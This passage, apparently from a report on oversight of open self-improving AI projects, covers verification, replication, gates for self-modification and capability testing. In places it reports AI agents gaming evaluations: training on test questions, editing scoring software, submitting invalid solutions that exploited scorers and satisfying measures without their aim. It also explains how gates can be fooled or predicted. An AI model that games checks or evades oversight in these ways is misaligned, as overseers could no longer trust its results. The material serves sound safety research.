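### Combining updates from people who may be lying

Combining strangers' updates with a plain average is risky because one participant can outweigh all the others. If five participants propose to change a weight by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100, the mean is 20.8. The median is 1.0, and a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, is 1.03.

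Covenant-72B still averaged the updates, but first rescaled them relative to their median size. In the example, the 100 would shrink to about 1.0, and the mean would be 1.0. But this limits the size of an update, not its direction. If the last participant had sent −100, that update would have shrunk to −1.0 and the mean would have been 0.6.

Small, coordinated errors are harder to exclude than a single enormous one. Suppose five honest participants send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and four colluding ones all send 0.85. The median falls from 1.0 to 0.85, although the colluders' figure is within the range of the honest ones. Over 1,000 rounds, random errors of 0.15 partly cancel and typically leave a total error of about 5, but a constant error of 0.15 adds up to 150. If the colluders are in the majority, they can set the median to anything they like, so these rules depend on the project's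 defences against Sybil attacks.

The same rules can discard honest updates. Suppose nine participants train on English text and one on Welsh. For a weight that matters only in Welsh, nine of the updates will be close to 0 and the tenth might be 5. The mean is about 0.5, but the median is about 0, so using the median leaves the weight almost unchanged and loses what the model would have learned about Welsh.

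Lidin and colleagues avoid this problem by giving everyone similar samples of the same data. That works well when people are only lending computing power, but it would work badly for a hospital or a Welsh-speaking community that wanted to train on text nobody else had, because its updates would look as odd as an attacker's. The project would have to examine that text and test its effect separately, as it would with any other contributed data.

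### Repeating some of the work

A good score shows that an update helps with prediction, but not that the participant did the job as instructed. To find that out, somebody has to repeat at least part of the work. If a project repeats a random fraction *p* of all jobs, the chance of catching a participant who cheats *k* times is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If 5 percent of jobs are repeated, a participant who cheats on 60 jobs has a 95 percent chance of being caught, but one who cheats on a single job has only a 5 percent chance.

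Random checks backed by a deposit can be enough to deter people who cheat to save money. If faking a job saves a dollar and the project checks one job in 20, cheating loses money on average when getting caught forfeits a deposit of more than $19. But a saboteur may not care about losing a deposit or an account, and may need to cheat only once, for instance by returning a false score for an important safety test. The project should therefore choose most of its checks at random, but always repeat the few jobs that decide whether a change passes a gate.

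Spot checks are more practical when checking a job takes less computing than doing it. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect arranged this while training a model with 32 billion weights to solve mathematics and coding problems. Outsiders' machines generated answers, and trusted machines used those answers to update the weights. The outsiders' machines did about 4.5 times as much computing as the trusted machines, but never sent in weight updates.

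Each answer came with a compact record of the model's internal calculations, which takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A trusted machine checked the answer by running it through the same model and comparing the two sets of calculations. Checking is up to 100 times faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the text at once instead of producing it piece by piece. *TOPLOC* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, reports that it caught every unauthorised change of model, prompt or numerical precision in its tests, with no false alarms.

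A participant could also use the right model but submit only convenient work. Jaghouar and colleagues assigned the problems by formula so nobody could pick easy ones, and checked that participants hadn't cut answers short to save computing time. Anyone whose work failed a check paid a penalty and had to leave. The checks on reported rewards, which record whether an answer was right, were weaker. The paper describes a test that the rewards fell within set limits, which wouldn't catch a wrong answer marked as right. A seed AI project should recalculate the rewards itself, because they determine what the model learns.

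### When honest machines disagree

Two machines can do the same job and get different results even if nobody has tampered with either, because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more figures but add numbers in different orders, so their results differ slightly.

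A project can allow for small differences in results, as the *TOPLOC* method does. The limit is hard to set, because a loose one lets small dishonest changes through and a strict one punishes honest people. If honest work had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each check, an honest participant would have a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in 1,000 checks.

Gensyn, a company that builds tools for decentralised AI, removed the differences instead. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents software that makes different chips do arithmetic in the same order, so that honestly computed results match exactly. The software added less than 30 percent to the time for large matrix multiplications, the main calculation in AI models, and about 60 percent for training or running a model with about a billion weights.

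Exact matches make disputes much easier to settle. The project gives the same job to two or more providers, and if their results differ, a referee looks for the point where the computations first diverged. In a dispute over a training run of 8,000 steps, each provider sends 20 hashes of its weights, taken every 400 steps. The referee finds the first pair that differ, then asks for hashes taken every 20 steps within that stretch, and finally for hashes of each step, so three rounds are enough to find the disputed step. The referee then narrows the dispute to one operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication, and repeats only that operation.

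The result is correct as long as at least one provider is honest, which is a much weaker requirement than an honest majority. But if every provider returns the same false result, no dispute arises. An attacker with many accounts might control all the providers for a job, so the project should assign providers at random and sometimes do the job itself.

This method at least doubles the computing that each job requires. Of the alternatives, a cryptographic proof gives the strongest guarantee, since it shows that a provider ran a program correctly without anyone else repeating the run. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the job itself. Proving one training step of a network with 125 million weights took about 15 minutes.

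A closed company can skip most of these checks because it controls its machines. It still has to look for faulty chips and dishonest staff, but it doesn't have to treat every result as possibly faked. An open project with a million hours of donated computing might get less than half a million hours of useful work, because the checks would use up the rest.

### Results that contributors report

Some contributors will send only a claim, for example that a new training method reduces errors by 3 percent. The claim may be false because someone made it up, because the result was due to chance, or because the method works only on the contributor's own model and hardware.

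AI agents have already inflated their own results. Clark describes PostTrainBench, a test in which agents had ten hours and one chip to improve a small language model. Some agents trained the model on the test questions, sometimes after disguising them as new examples. One changed the scoring software to raise its score, and another submitted a model that someone else had already improved. The more capable agents were better at finding such shortcuts. A contributor could pass on results like these without knowing what the agent had done.

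The protection a project gets depends on who does the measuring:

| Who measures the result | What this prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The contributor | Nothing by itself | Invented figures, altered scoring software, lucky runs |
| Another participant | Most invented figures and many lucky runs | Both accounts may belong to one person, or both people may use the same faulty test |
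| The project, on its own machines | Invented figures and altered scoring software | The model may have trained on the test questions, and the project has to pay for the computing |

Before relying on its own measurement, the project also needs questions that contributors haven't seen. Closed companies need the same precautions when their agents run experiments, although they can inspect the agents' records more easily.

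community.computer makes outside checks fairly easy. One command repeats somebody else's experiment, and another lists only the experiments that someone has reproduced. In autoresearch@home, by contrast, an agent could adopt a lucky result before anyone had repeated it.

Even a modest amount of replication helps a great deal. Suppose contributors try 1,000 ideas, of which 50 work. A typical test detects 80 percent of the good ideas and wrongly passes 5 percent of the bad ones. The project will receive 40 true reports of success and about 48 false ones. If somebody independently repeats those 88 tests, 32 true reports and about two false ones will pass again. The share that is true rises from 45 to 93 percent, and the repeats take less than a tenth of the work of the original tests.

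Replication makes the project lose eight of the good ideas, because they fail the second time. It only removes errors that come from chance, so if the test itself is faulty, everyone who repeats it will get the same wrong answer.

False results do more harm when later experiments build on them. If a new experiment relies on ten findings that each have a 93 percent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is just under half. *Metascience Experiments*, a collection of open-source prototypes, includes a tool that gives findings confidence scores, meant to stop false positives from spreading through chains of automated research. The collection's page has no test results for the tool.

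How much a project can measure for itself depends on the claim. If a contributor says that a finished model scores 80 percent on a test, the project can run the test. If a contributor says that a new method trains better models, the project has to train at least two models, one with the method and one without. It can do that when a run takes five minutes, but probably not when a run needs hundreds of chips for several weeks. For the largest experiments, it may have to rely on public records of the run and on smaller replications.

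### Answers that a program can check

The project needs to trust contributors least when a program can check their answers directly. Gensyn's *RL Swarm* has models answer mathematics problems, criticise one another's answers and vote on them. A model earns the reward for choosing an answer only if the answer is also mathematically correct, so the models can't earn it just by agreeing.

EinsteinArena applies the same principle to open mathematical problems, where nobody knows the best answer. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a public website where anyone's AI agents can work on these problems. Each problem has a discussion board, a leaderboard and a public program that scores answers. The site opened on 19 March 2026, and by May its agents had found new best-known answers to 11 of the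 15 problems. Some of the gains were tiny, and one changed only the seventh decimal place.

The best-known result concerns the kissing number, which is how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. In 11 dimensions nobody knows, but for about 40 years the largest known arrangement had 582 balls. By 2025 the record was 593.

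One agent on the site posted an arrangement of 594 balls that still overlapped slightly. Another agent, KawaiiCorgi, reduced its error from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰, found that many of the values describing the arrangement were almost whole numbers, and rounded them to get an exact solution. Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend the work to 604 balls. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) reports that another multi-agent system, The Station, later also produced exact arrangements of 604 balls.

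Finding such an arrangement is very hard, but a program can check one quickly by comparing about 182,000 pairs of balls. The site therefore doesn't require anyone to say who runs the agents. A person with 100 fake accounts can flood the discussion board but can't get an invalid arrangement accepted.

The organisers had to keep repairing the scoring programs because agents pushing for better scores submitted some invalid solutions that the programs accepted. The program for the kissing number couldn't measure overlaps precisely enough, so the organisers rewrote it to work to 80 digits. Since even programs that compare distances between balls needed this much repair, a seed AI project should expect to find many more faults in its tests of behaviour.

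### Proofs from people nobody has to trust

The Equational Theories Project applied the same idea to formal proofs. The mathematician Terence Tao launched it in September 2024 to study algebraic laws, such as *x* ◇ *y* = *y* ◇ *x* for some operation ◇. Participants took the 4,694 simplest laws and asked whether the first law implies the second for every ordered pair of different laws, a total of 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

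*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 14 April 2025 more than 50 contributors around the world had settled all of the project's questions about which laws imply which others. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. Lean checked about 598,000 of the answers directly, and other programs worked out the rest from those. For example, if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. The hardest question took several months and more than 4,000 lines of proof.

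In ordinary mathematics, a few people who know one another check each other's work. Bolan and colleagues point out that this doesn't scale to dozens of strangers using many different tools. The Polymath projects, which were earlier online collaborations, relied on human moderators to review contributions. With Lean, people can accept a proof without knowing who wrote it or even understanding it. Lean's kernel checks every proof the same way, so a proof that passes is as reliable from a beginner, a fraud or an AI model as from Tao.

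Lean confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended, so maintainers still had to review definitions and theorems by hand. Lean's kernel can also contain bugs, though these are rare, and a contributor might slip in an extra assumption that makes a proof trivial. The project used additional checking programs to guard against both problems, but nobody had formally verified the scripts that ran all these checks.

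### Why "this AI is safe" has no such checker

To check a seed AI in this way, somebody would first have to write "this AI is safe" as an exact statement. That statement would have to define harm and cover every situation the AI might face, and nobody knows how to write it. Even a narrower claim, such as "this AI will never deceive its users", depends on concepts with no agreed mathematical definition.

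Proving the statement would be the next obstacle, because it would cover billions of weights that people can't read and a practically unlimited number of possible inputs. Since a seed AI keeps changing, the project would also need a new proof for each version.

For now, a project has to rely on tests, and passing a safety test is weaker evidence than passing a test in mathematics. An arrangement of balls that passes a sound scoring program is a solution, whatever its author was trying to do, but an AI that passes 1,000 safety tests may still do something terrible in a situation that none of them covered. EinsteinArena can safely publish its scoring programs because a good score is the goal. If a project publishes all its safety tests, contributors can train a model to pass them without making it any safer.

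Proofs can still protect parts of the software around the model. Clark reports that the organisation behind Lean had an AI agent rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, with a machine-checked proof that decompressing data always returns the original. A seed AI project could try to prove that its merging software never installs a change without two people's approval. The proof would be valid even if the seed AI had written it, but it wouldn't show that the two people were right to approve the change.

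## Approving a self-improvement step

Nobody can prove that a whole seed AI is safe, but at each self-improvement step the project only has to decide whether to replace the running version with the proposed one. People review the code, and a gate tests how the changed system behaves. How much of the decision the project can leave to the gate depends on how often the gate is wrong and how easily someone can undo its mistakes.

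### Installing only what the system can prove

*Gödel Machines* (2003), by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes the strictest possible test for approving a self-improvement step. A Gödel machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and its goal. Its proof searcher looks for a proof that installing a particular rewrite of the code would serve the goal better than continuing to search for a different one. When it finds such a proof, the machine installs the rewrite.

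The proof has to rule out waiting for something better, so Schmidhuber could show that each rewrite is the best possible one by the machine's own goal and axioms. The machine may rewrite any part of itself. In *2006* (2007), an essay on the history of AI, he added that it may even destroy its proof searcher if it can prove that this would help.

Such a machine would never install a change just because it did well on a test. But if its goal leaves out something people care about, it could correctly prove that sacrificing that thing is useful. Proofs about the outside world also have to start from assumed probabilities. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that these assumptions are arbitrary, so the proofs are no more reliable than ordinary statistical estimates.

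### The Löbian obstacle

An AI that hands over to a successor needs a more general proof, because it can't foresee every decision the successor will make. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem with such proofs that they called the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

Suppose an AI acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and reasons in the same formal system, *S*. Before it can approve the successor, it has to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If *X* stands for "this action is safe", the AI has to prove the following for every possible action:

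if *S* proves *X*, then *X* is true

Löb's theorem states that if a formal system *S* can prove the sentence "if *S* proves *X*, then *X* is true", it can also prove *X* itself. Suppose an AI could prove that any action is safe if a successor with the same reasoning proves it safe. The AI could then prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones, and its proofs would be worthless. So if the AI's reasoning is sound, it can't prove that a successor with the same reasoning is sound too.

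The AI could instead approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. Researchers have found partial ways around this. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions two constructions in which each agent in an endless line can justify starting the next, and none falls below a set level of reasoning power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the rules of the logic, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust over a limited period. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a harder version of the problem, in which the successor is more intelligent than the system that must approve it.

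The obstacle applies to systems that require proof. An AI, or the people in charge of it, can still test a successor and accept some risk of being wrong.

### Why every automatic gate makes mistakes

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that a gate requiring proof before it accepts a change never accepts a bad change but fails to accept infinitely many real improvements. They also proved that no fully automatic gate can accept every improvement and nothing else if it must reach a verdict on every program that anyone might submit.

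If the current version of a system always fails a certain task, somebody can submit a new version that contains a copy of the gate. The new version runs the gate on itself, then fails the task if the gate accepts it and solves the task if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. A gate that makes random choices has the same problem, even if it only has to be right two-thirds of the time.

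Hiding the gate's code doesn't eliminate versions that can fool it, but it makes them harder for a contributor to build. An open project that publishes its gates loses this protection. A closed company keeps it against outsiders, but the company's own AI may learn to predict the gate's decisions from past ones. The theorem doesn't cover gates that use human judgement, which is a reason to involve people but not evidence that they judge well.

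A gate can avoid the paradox by running each new version for a limited time and judging only what it does in that time. A version that tries to run the whole gate inside itself will run out of time and fail. But Moser and colleagues found that time limits can let a system get steadily worse while its score rises. Suppose a system can do all 20 of its tasks, but too slowly for the limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes it fast enough at one more task but unable to do one of the remaining slow ones. The gate approves every update, and after ten of them the system scores 10 but can do only ten tasks. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the tests with a longer limit.

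### Two systems that test their own changes

Outside mathematics, developers can rarely prove that a change will help. A new testing tool might help one coding agent but hinder another, depending on how its language model was trained. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) therefore replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests.

Their system began with a simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. It could rewrite its own Python code, including its instructions, tools and way of working. It couldn't change the weights of the language model that powered it, or the program that ran the search. That program kept an archive of agents and repeated these steps:

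1. It picked an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent read the records of its own tests, chose a weakness and edited its code to fix it.
3. The program tested the new agent on coding tasks.
4. The new agent joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Keeping the weaker agents helped. Two ancestors of the best agent had scored worse than their own parents, and the system made less progress when it always built on its latest version. A seed AI project could likewise keep weak versions for research and apply its strictest gate only to the versions it deploys. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform as a group.

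*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier system, in which a fixed procedure determined how the agent chose its next improvement. A hyperagent can also rewrite that procedure. In the main experiments, it still couldn't change the model's weights, the tests or the rule for choosing parents.

| System and task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, repairing real software (SWE-bench) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
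| Darwin Gödel Machine, 50 coding exercises used in the search (Polyglot) | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, all Polyglot exercises | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Hyperagents, 50 Polyglot exercises used in the search | 14.0% | 34.0% |
| Hyperagents, all Polyglot exercises | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Hyperagents, predicting which papers a conference accepted | 0% | 71.0% |
| Hyperagents, writing reward rules to train a robot (score, not a percentage) | 0.060 | 0.372 |

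The Hyperagents results are medians of five runs. The starting score of zero on conference papers is misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format.

Much of the coding improvement carried over to other tests. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run solved 28.9 percent of the exercises in Polyglot, which was not used in that run. The starting agent solved about half as many.

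Hyperagents also provides some of the best evidence that a system can get better at making improvements. The researchers let hyperagents develop on tasks involving conference papers and robots, then gave the part of each one that writes changes a new task, improving a program that grades mathematics solutions. In 50 rounds it raised the program's score from 0 to 0.62, while the original version of that part made no progress in a typical run. Some of this gain, too, came from learning the right answer format. In its earlier runs, the system had added a record of past scores and a memory of what had worked, and both probably help with any task.

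Both teams ran their agents in sandboxes with time limits, logged every change and had people monitor the runs. The Hyperagents team also cut off general internet access and hid the final test tasks from the agents. As The Decoder reported, the Darwin Gödel Machine still sometimes satisfied a measure without achieving what the measure was meant to track. The *Hyperagents* paper acknowledges that hiding the final tests doesn't prevent this during the search.

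### When a change can go live without a person

Uniphore, a company that runs AI agents for other businesses, has a platform that repairs its agents automatically. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, used it to develop a rule for when such repairs can go ahead unattended. A change needs no human approval only if the platform has kept the old version and has measured the strength of the verifier that approves the change. In symbols, it may run unattended only if

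*g* = 0 and *σ* ≥ *σ*ₘᵢₙ

Here *g* is 0 if someone can undo the change by restoring the old version, and 1 if the old version is gone and someone has to create a replacement and get the verifier to approve it. Verifier strength, *σ*, measures how closely the verifier's verdicts agree with those of a trusted reference, and *σ*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest strength the project will accept. If either *g* or *σ* is unknown, the platform does not act and asks a person.

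The platform needs both a strong verifier and an easy way to restore the old version. Even a strong verifier makes occasional mistakes, which would be permanent if the old version were gone. If the verifier were weak, the platform would keep installing bad changes and removing them again.

A seed AI project could apply the rule like this:

| Change | Can the project put the old version back? | Is the verifier known to be strong enough? | Who decides |
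|---|---|---|---|
| A new line in the agent's instructions | Yes | Yes | The gate |
| New weights, with the old ones saved | Yes | Not yet measured | A person |
| Further training that overwrote the only copy of the weights | No | Yes | A person |
| A new model for the gate to use as its judge | Yes | No, because the old measurement no longer applies | A person |

The last kind of change also depends on who may alter a gate, which the project should have decided before accepting any work.

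### Measuring a verifier

Wang and Qi tested one verifier, a language model acting as a judge, on 80 attempts at airline customer-service tasks. Most of the reference verdicts came from a program that checked the airline's database.

| | Reference passes the attempt | Reference fails the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Judge admits it | 30 | 4 |
| Judge rejects it | 8 | 38 |

They measure strength by the Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. With *a* right admits, *b* right rejects, *c* false admits and *d* false rejects, it is

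*σ* = (*ab* − *cd*) / √((*a* + *c*)(*a* + *d*)(*b* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

This judge's score is (30 × 38 − 4 × 8) / √(34 × 38 × 42 × 46) = 1,108 / 1,580, or 0.70. A verifier that admits everything scores 0. The share of correct verdicts would be a poor substitute, because if 95 of 100 attempts were good, a verifier that admitted all 100 would be 95 percent accurate without checking anything.

The judge admitted 4 of the 42 bad attempts, a false-admit rate of about 10 percent. All four were attempts at the same task, so they count as one repeated mistake. Allowing for that, the true rate could be as high as 37 percent. To show that a verifier's false-admit rate is below 5 percent, a project would need to test it on the agent's failed attempts at about 59 different tasks, and the verifier would have to reject them all.

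Another of Uniphore's verifiers had stopped working without anyone noticing. It was meant to rate how varied a set of training data was, and to give lower scores to sets in which a few source tasks supplied most of the examples. In 9 of 37 settings it gave the same score however unbalanced the data was, and it reported no error. In the setting the company used, it returned 0.250 forty times in a row. All nine failures involved the smallest of the three models that Wang and Qi tried as judges.

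The simplest check is to remove whatever the verifier is meant to detect and see whether its score changes. This took Wang and Qi only 40 calls to the model. They repaired the verifier by adding a rule that caps the score at 0.10 if one source task supplies more than half the examples. The new wording worked in 30 of 30 trials, and the old wording in none. A seed AI project should repeat such checks whenever it changes the verifier's model, instructions or settings.

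### What an undo can restore

When Wang and Qi restored an agent's saved instructions, its behaviour returned to normal. They then hid the old instructions and had a model write three replacements. Two runs of the unchanged agent gave the same outcome on 98 percent of tasks, but agents using the replacements matched the original on only 75, 83 and 90 percent. The gate rejected all three, so a project that relied on model-written replacements would have been unable to undo the bad change.

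Restoring the old version of an agent, even perfectly, doesn't reverse actions the agent took while a change was live, such as issuing a refund or deleting a file. While three approved changes were live, they altered the outcomes of 17 percent of tasks, beyond the normal variation between runs. The average score hardly moved because 20 outcomes went from pass to fail and 18 went from fail to pass, so a project that watched only the average would have missed this effect.

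For a seed AI, these after-effects can include training data and code that later versions have already used. The project would then have to trace and recheck those versions, as it would with a poisoned batch of data. Saved copies therefore become less useful over time, and a project should test a new version before it produces anything that later versions will use. An open project that publishes every version also has to allow for copies it can't recall.

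### How far the evidence for the rule goes

Wang and Qi expected weaker verifiers to choose worse changes. To test this, they made verifiers of known strength by randomly reversing some of the reference's verdicts. A verifier with a strength near 0 chose changes that did 6.7 percentage points worse than a perfect verifier's choices. But they had only 20 test tasks, and the trend was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23). A second experiment, on retail tasks, showed no trend. They estimated that a proper test would need about 220 tasks. Their experiments therefore don't show how strong a verifier has to be, and each project would have to work out its own minimum.

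The only changes they tested from start to finish were to an agent's instructions, not its weights. They also excluded hostile and misaligned agents, which is the most important limit for an open seed AI project. A judge that wrongly admits 10 percent of ordinary bad work may admit a much larger share of work designed to fool it. A closed company has fewer hostile contributors but has the same problem if its own AI is misaligned.

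The rule is still a sensible minimum. Keeping old versions takes few resources, and nobody should rely on a gate whose error rate they don't know. But an open project should require human approval whenever the rule isn't met, and sometimes even when it is.

### Adding another gate

Suppose again that the project receives 1,000 changes a month, 20 of them harmful. A gate with a 10 percent false-admit rate would let through two harmful changes a month. At 37 percent, the upper limit for Wang and Qi's judge, it would let through about seven. These figures are illustrative, because the judge graded attempts at tasks, not whole changes.

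If the project adds another gate with the same error rate, and their errors are independent, the new gate misses a tenth of the harmful changes the old one let through. That leaves 0.2 harmful changes a month, or about one every five months. If both gates miss exactly the same changes, two harmful changes a month still get in.

Two verdicts from the same judge aren't independent, as the four false admits from one task suggest. Switching to a different model may not help either. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) warns that models trained on similar data can share blind spots. The project can check for this by giving both gates the same 100 changes known to be harmful. If each gate misses ten, independent gates should have about one miss in common. If they have eight in common, the new gate adds very little.

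Gates that work in different ways are more likely to make different mistakes. A project could combine a language model with ordinary software tests, but it should measure how well those tests work too. Pu and colleagues describe TeSearch, which searches for small but effective sets of tests. On one coding agent, the tests it found caught 59.9 percent of revisions that changed the agent's behaviour, while the agent's existing tests caught 25.3 percent.

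Each extra gate also rejects more good work. Wang and Qi's judge rejected 21 percent of good attempts. At that rate, one gate would reject about 206 of the 980 harmless changes, and two independent gates would reject about 368. Contributors whose changes are rejected may resubmit, complain or start a fork.

The same figures show why a project shouldn't rely on *σ* alone. The judge scored 0.70 when about half the attempts were bad, but with the same error rates on 980 harmless changes and 20 harmful ones, it would score only about 0.23, because nearly everything it rejected would be harmless. Wang and Qi recommend measuring strength on a balanced set of cases and setting a separate limit on false admits.

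### Why the best of many trials looks too good

Even on an honest, accurate test, the winner's score overstates its quality because the top scorer has usually been luckier than most, as with the lucky scripts in autoresearch@home.

Suppose 80 agents are equally good, and each has a 30 percent chance of solving any given task. On a test of 50 tasks, the best of them will typically score about 46 percent. On a test of 1,000 tasks, it will score only about 33 or 34 percent. If the candidates also differ in real quality, the winner's true gain is roughly

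observed gain × *v* / (*v* + *w*)

where *v* measures how much the candidates' real quality varies and *w* how much luck varies (both as variances). If the two are equal, about half the winner's lead is luck.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's results fit this pattern. It gained 24 percentage points on the 50 Polyglot exercises used in the search, but only 16.5 on the full set. The full set included those 50 exercises, so the gain on the rest was smaller still. The gap was narrower for Hyperagents, which gained 20 points on the 50 exercises and 18.3 on the full set.

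Wang and Qi found a larger gap, of 20 points, between the winning change's score in training and its score on new tasks, even with a perfect verifier. They attributed about 11 points to choosing the luckiest candidate and most of the rest to the training tasks being easier. Neither figure was statistically significant, and the gap disappeared on the retail tasks. The effect is certain in theory, but its size varies.

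Open projects are especially exposed to it, because they attract so many candidates. They can reduce it in several ways:

- **Retest the winner on new tasks.** Nobody should have used these tasks to choose it. The project also needs to replace them regularly, since each decision based on a test reveals something about it.
- **Use a cautious estimate.** The gate can compare the low end of the winner's likely range with the current version, instead of comparing the winner's best score.
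- **Limit the total chance of error.** If a gate has a 5 percent chance of accepting each worthless change, it will almost certainly accept at least one in 100. Lowering the chance to 0.05 percent per change keeps the total below 5 percent, but real improvements then need much stronger evidence. Pu and colleagues describe a method called SGM that divides an allowance for errors among successive updates.

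A system can also seem better at improving itself just because it was given more trials. To find out whether a new method of proposing changes is better than the old one, the project has to give both methods the same amount of computing.

Selection can favour harmful behaviour as well as luck. Gong and colleagues measure this by comparing the candidates that a gate chooses with all the candidates it could have chosen:

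shift in risk = average risk of the chosen changes − average risk of all proposed changes

Suppose one of two proposed agents takes a harmful action in 10 percent of cases and the other in 30 percent, for an average of 20 percent. An approval gate that always picks the riskier agent, perhaps because that agent finishes more tasks by ignoring permissions, raises the risk ten percentage points above that average. The project can detect this only if it also keeps and tests the rejected candidates.

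### Drift over many versions

Small, acceptable losses can add up to a large one. Suppose a gate allows each new version to score one percentage point lower on a safety test than the version before. After 15 versions, a system that began at 95 percent could be down to 80, despite passing every time. The gate should therefore also compare each version with a fixed early one. Pu and colleagues report that a method called ReSI does something similar, requiring every new model to meet certain thresholds set relative to the initial model.

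Pu and colleagues also collect evidence that behaviour can drift without anyone intending it. Further training on harmless data made two language models more willing to comply with harmful requests. In another study, a web-browsing agent took more unsafe actions after it stored memories of successful work. Storing memories of refusals reduced unsafe actions, but the agent then refused too many legitimate requests.

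The judges can also become less reliable. In one study, AI-written reviews became more favourable while the code they were reviewing got worse. In another, researchers let a system revise its tests along with its skills. When they removed the fixed reference points, almost everything passed one of the tests.

Gong and colleagues recommend keeping old versions of both the system and the judge, so that the project can tell which of them has changed. Suppose the original judge gave version 1 a safety score of 95, and the current judge gives version 10 a score of 96. If the original judge gives version 10 only 88, the apparent gain comes from a more lenient judge. But an old judge may miss new kinds of failure, so the project needs to use both old and current judges.

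There is still little evidence for drift over many generations of self-improvement. Gong and colleagues point out that many of the studies show how one round of training changes behaviour, not whether the changes accumulate. The longer self-improvement experiments that Pu and colleagues compare covered 15 rounds of self-editing, two cycles of training and 100 rounds of search, and they mostly measured ability. Few researchers have tracked both ability and safety while a system revised the procedure it used to improve itself. Until more do, a project can't assume a gate that worked for ten versions will work for a hundred.

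### Safe changes that are dangerous together

If a gate tests changes one at a time, two changes that are harmful only in combination can both pass. Suppose one contributor lets the seed AI's coding agent read private error logs, which helps it find bugs. Another lets it post bug reports on a public website. Each change passes every test, because an agent with only the first change can't publish anything, and an agent with only the second can't see anything private. An agent with both could publish users' passwords from the logs.

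The project can catch some of these combinations by testing each change on a copy of the system that includes everything approved so far. The later of the two changes would then fail, as long as a test checked for leaked passwords. But if two gates test the changes at the same time on separate copies of the old version, both will pass. The project therefore has to retest the combined version before it goes live.

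The project can't test every combination of changes. If about 775 changes pass the gate in a month, there are about 300,000 possible pairs, and some dangers may need three or more changes. Gong and colleagues say it is an open problem which safety properties will survive a long series of different updates, even if each update preserves them separately. They recommend stronger checks for changes to parts that many others depend on, such as shared tools, permissions and the gates. The project should also record which changes give the agent new access to information and which give it new ways to act, so that it can test combinations of the two first.

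## Testing the whole system, narrowing access and stopping

A gate compares a proposed version with an earlier one. It doesn't show whether the whole system has become able to do something dangerous, and changes that make the system more capable are more likely to pass. If each of 40 changes makes the system 2 percent better at research, no single change looks alarming, but the system ends up 2.2 times as good. The project therefore also needs to test the complete system, with all its tools and access, and to decide beforehand what it will do if the results are bad.

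### What to test

Anthropic's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), set thresholds for several abilities. A seed AI project could adapt three of these thresholds.

| Ability | What would be dangerous | How a project might test it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge | Significantly helping people with a basic science education to make chemical or biological weapons | Outside experts judge how much the model adds to what people could find without it |
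| Autonomy | Pursuing a goal and hiding it, with access to something important | The agent does long tasks in a sealed copy of the project, with chances to get around a check |
| AI research | Replacing the research staff, or doubling the speed of progress | The agent tries to improve the system without human help |

Autonomy is a particular concern in a seed AI because the system may help train its successor and produce the evidence that the successor is safe. Anthropic warns that a misaligned AI inside an AI company could manipulate both the training and the evidence.

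Testers have to use methods that bring out what the system can do. In a 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10 percent of attempts, someone who tries 20 times has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Testers should therefore use the best of many trials to measure how much harm a version could do, even though it is a misleading way to choose between versions.

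If the project plans to publish the weights, the testers should also train the model further, because other people will. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security. It concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk.

### When to test, and who should do it

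Anthropic originally tested its models every three months. After finishing one round three days late, it extended the interval to six months so its staff wouldn't have to rush. A seed AI could change a lot in six months, so the project should also test it whenever its measured ability rises by a set amount, and before publishing weights or giving the agents new access.

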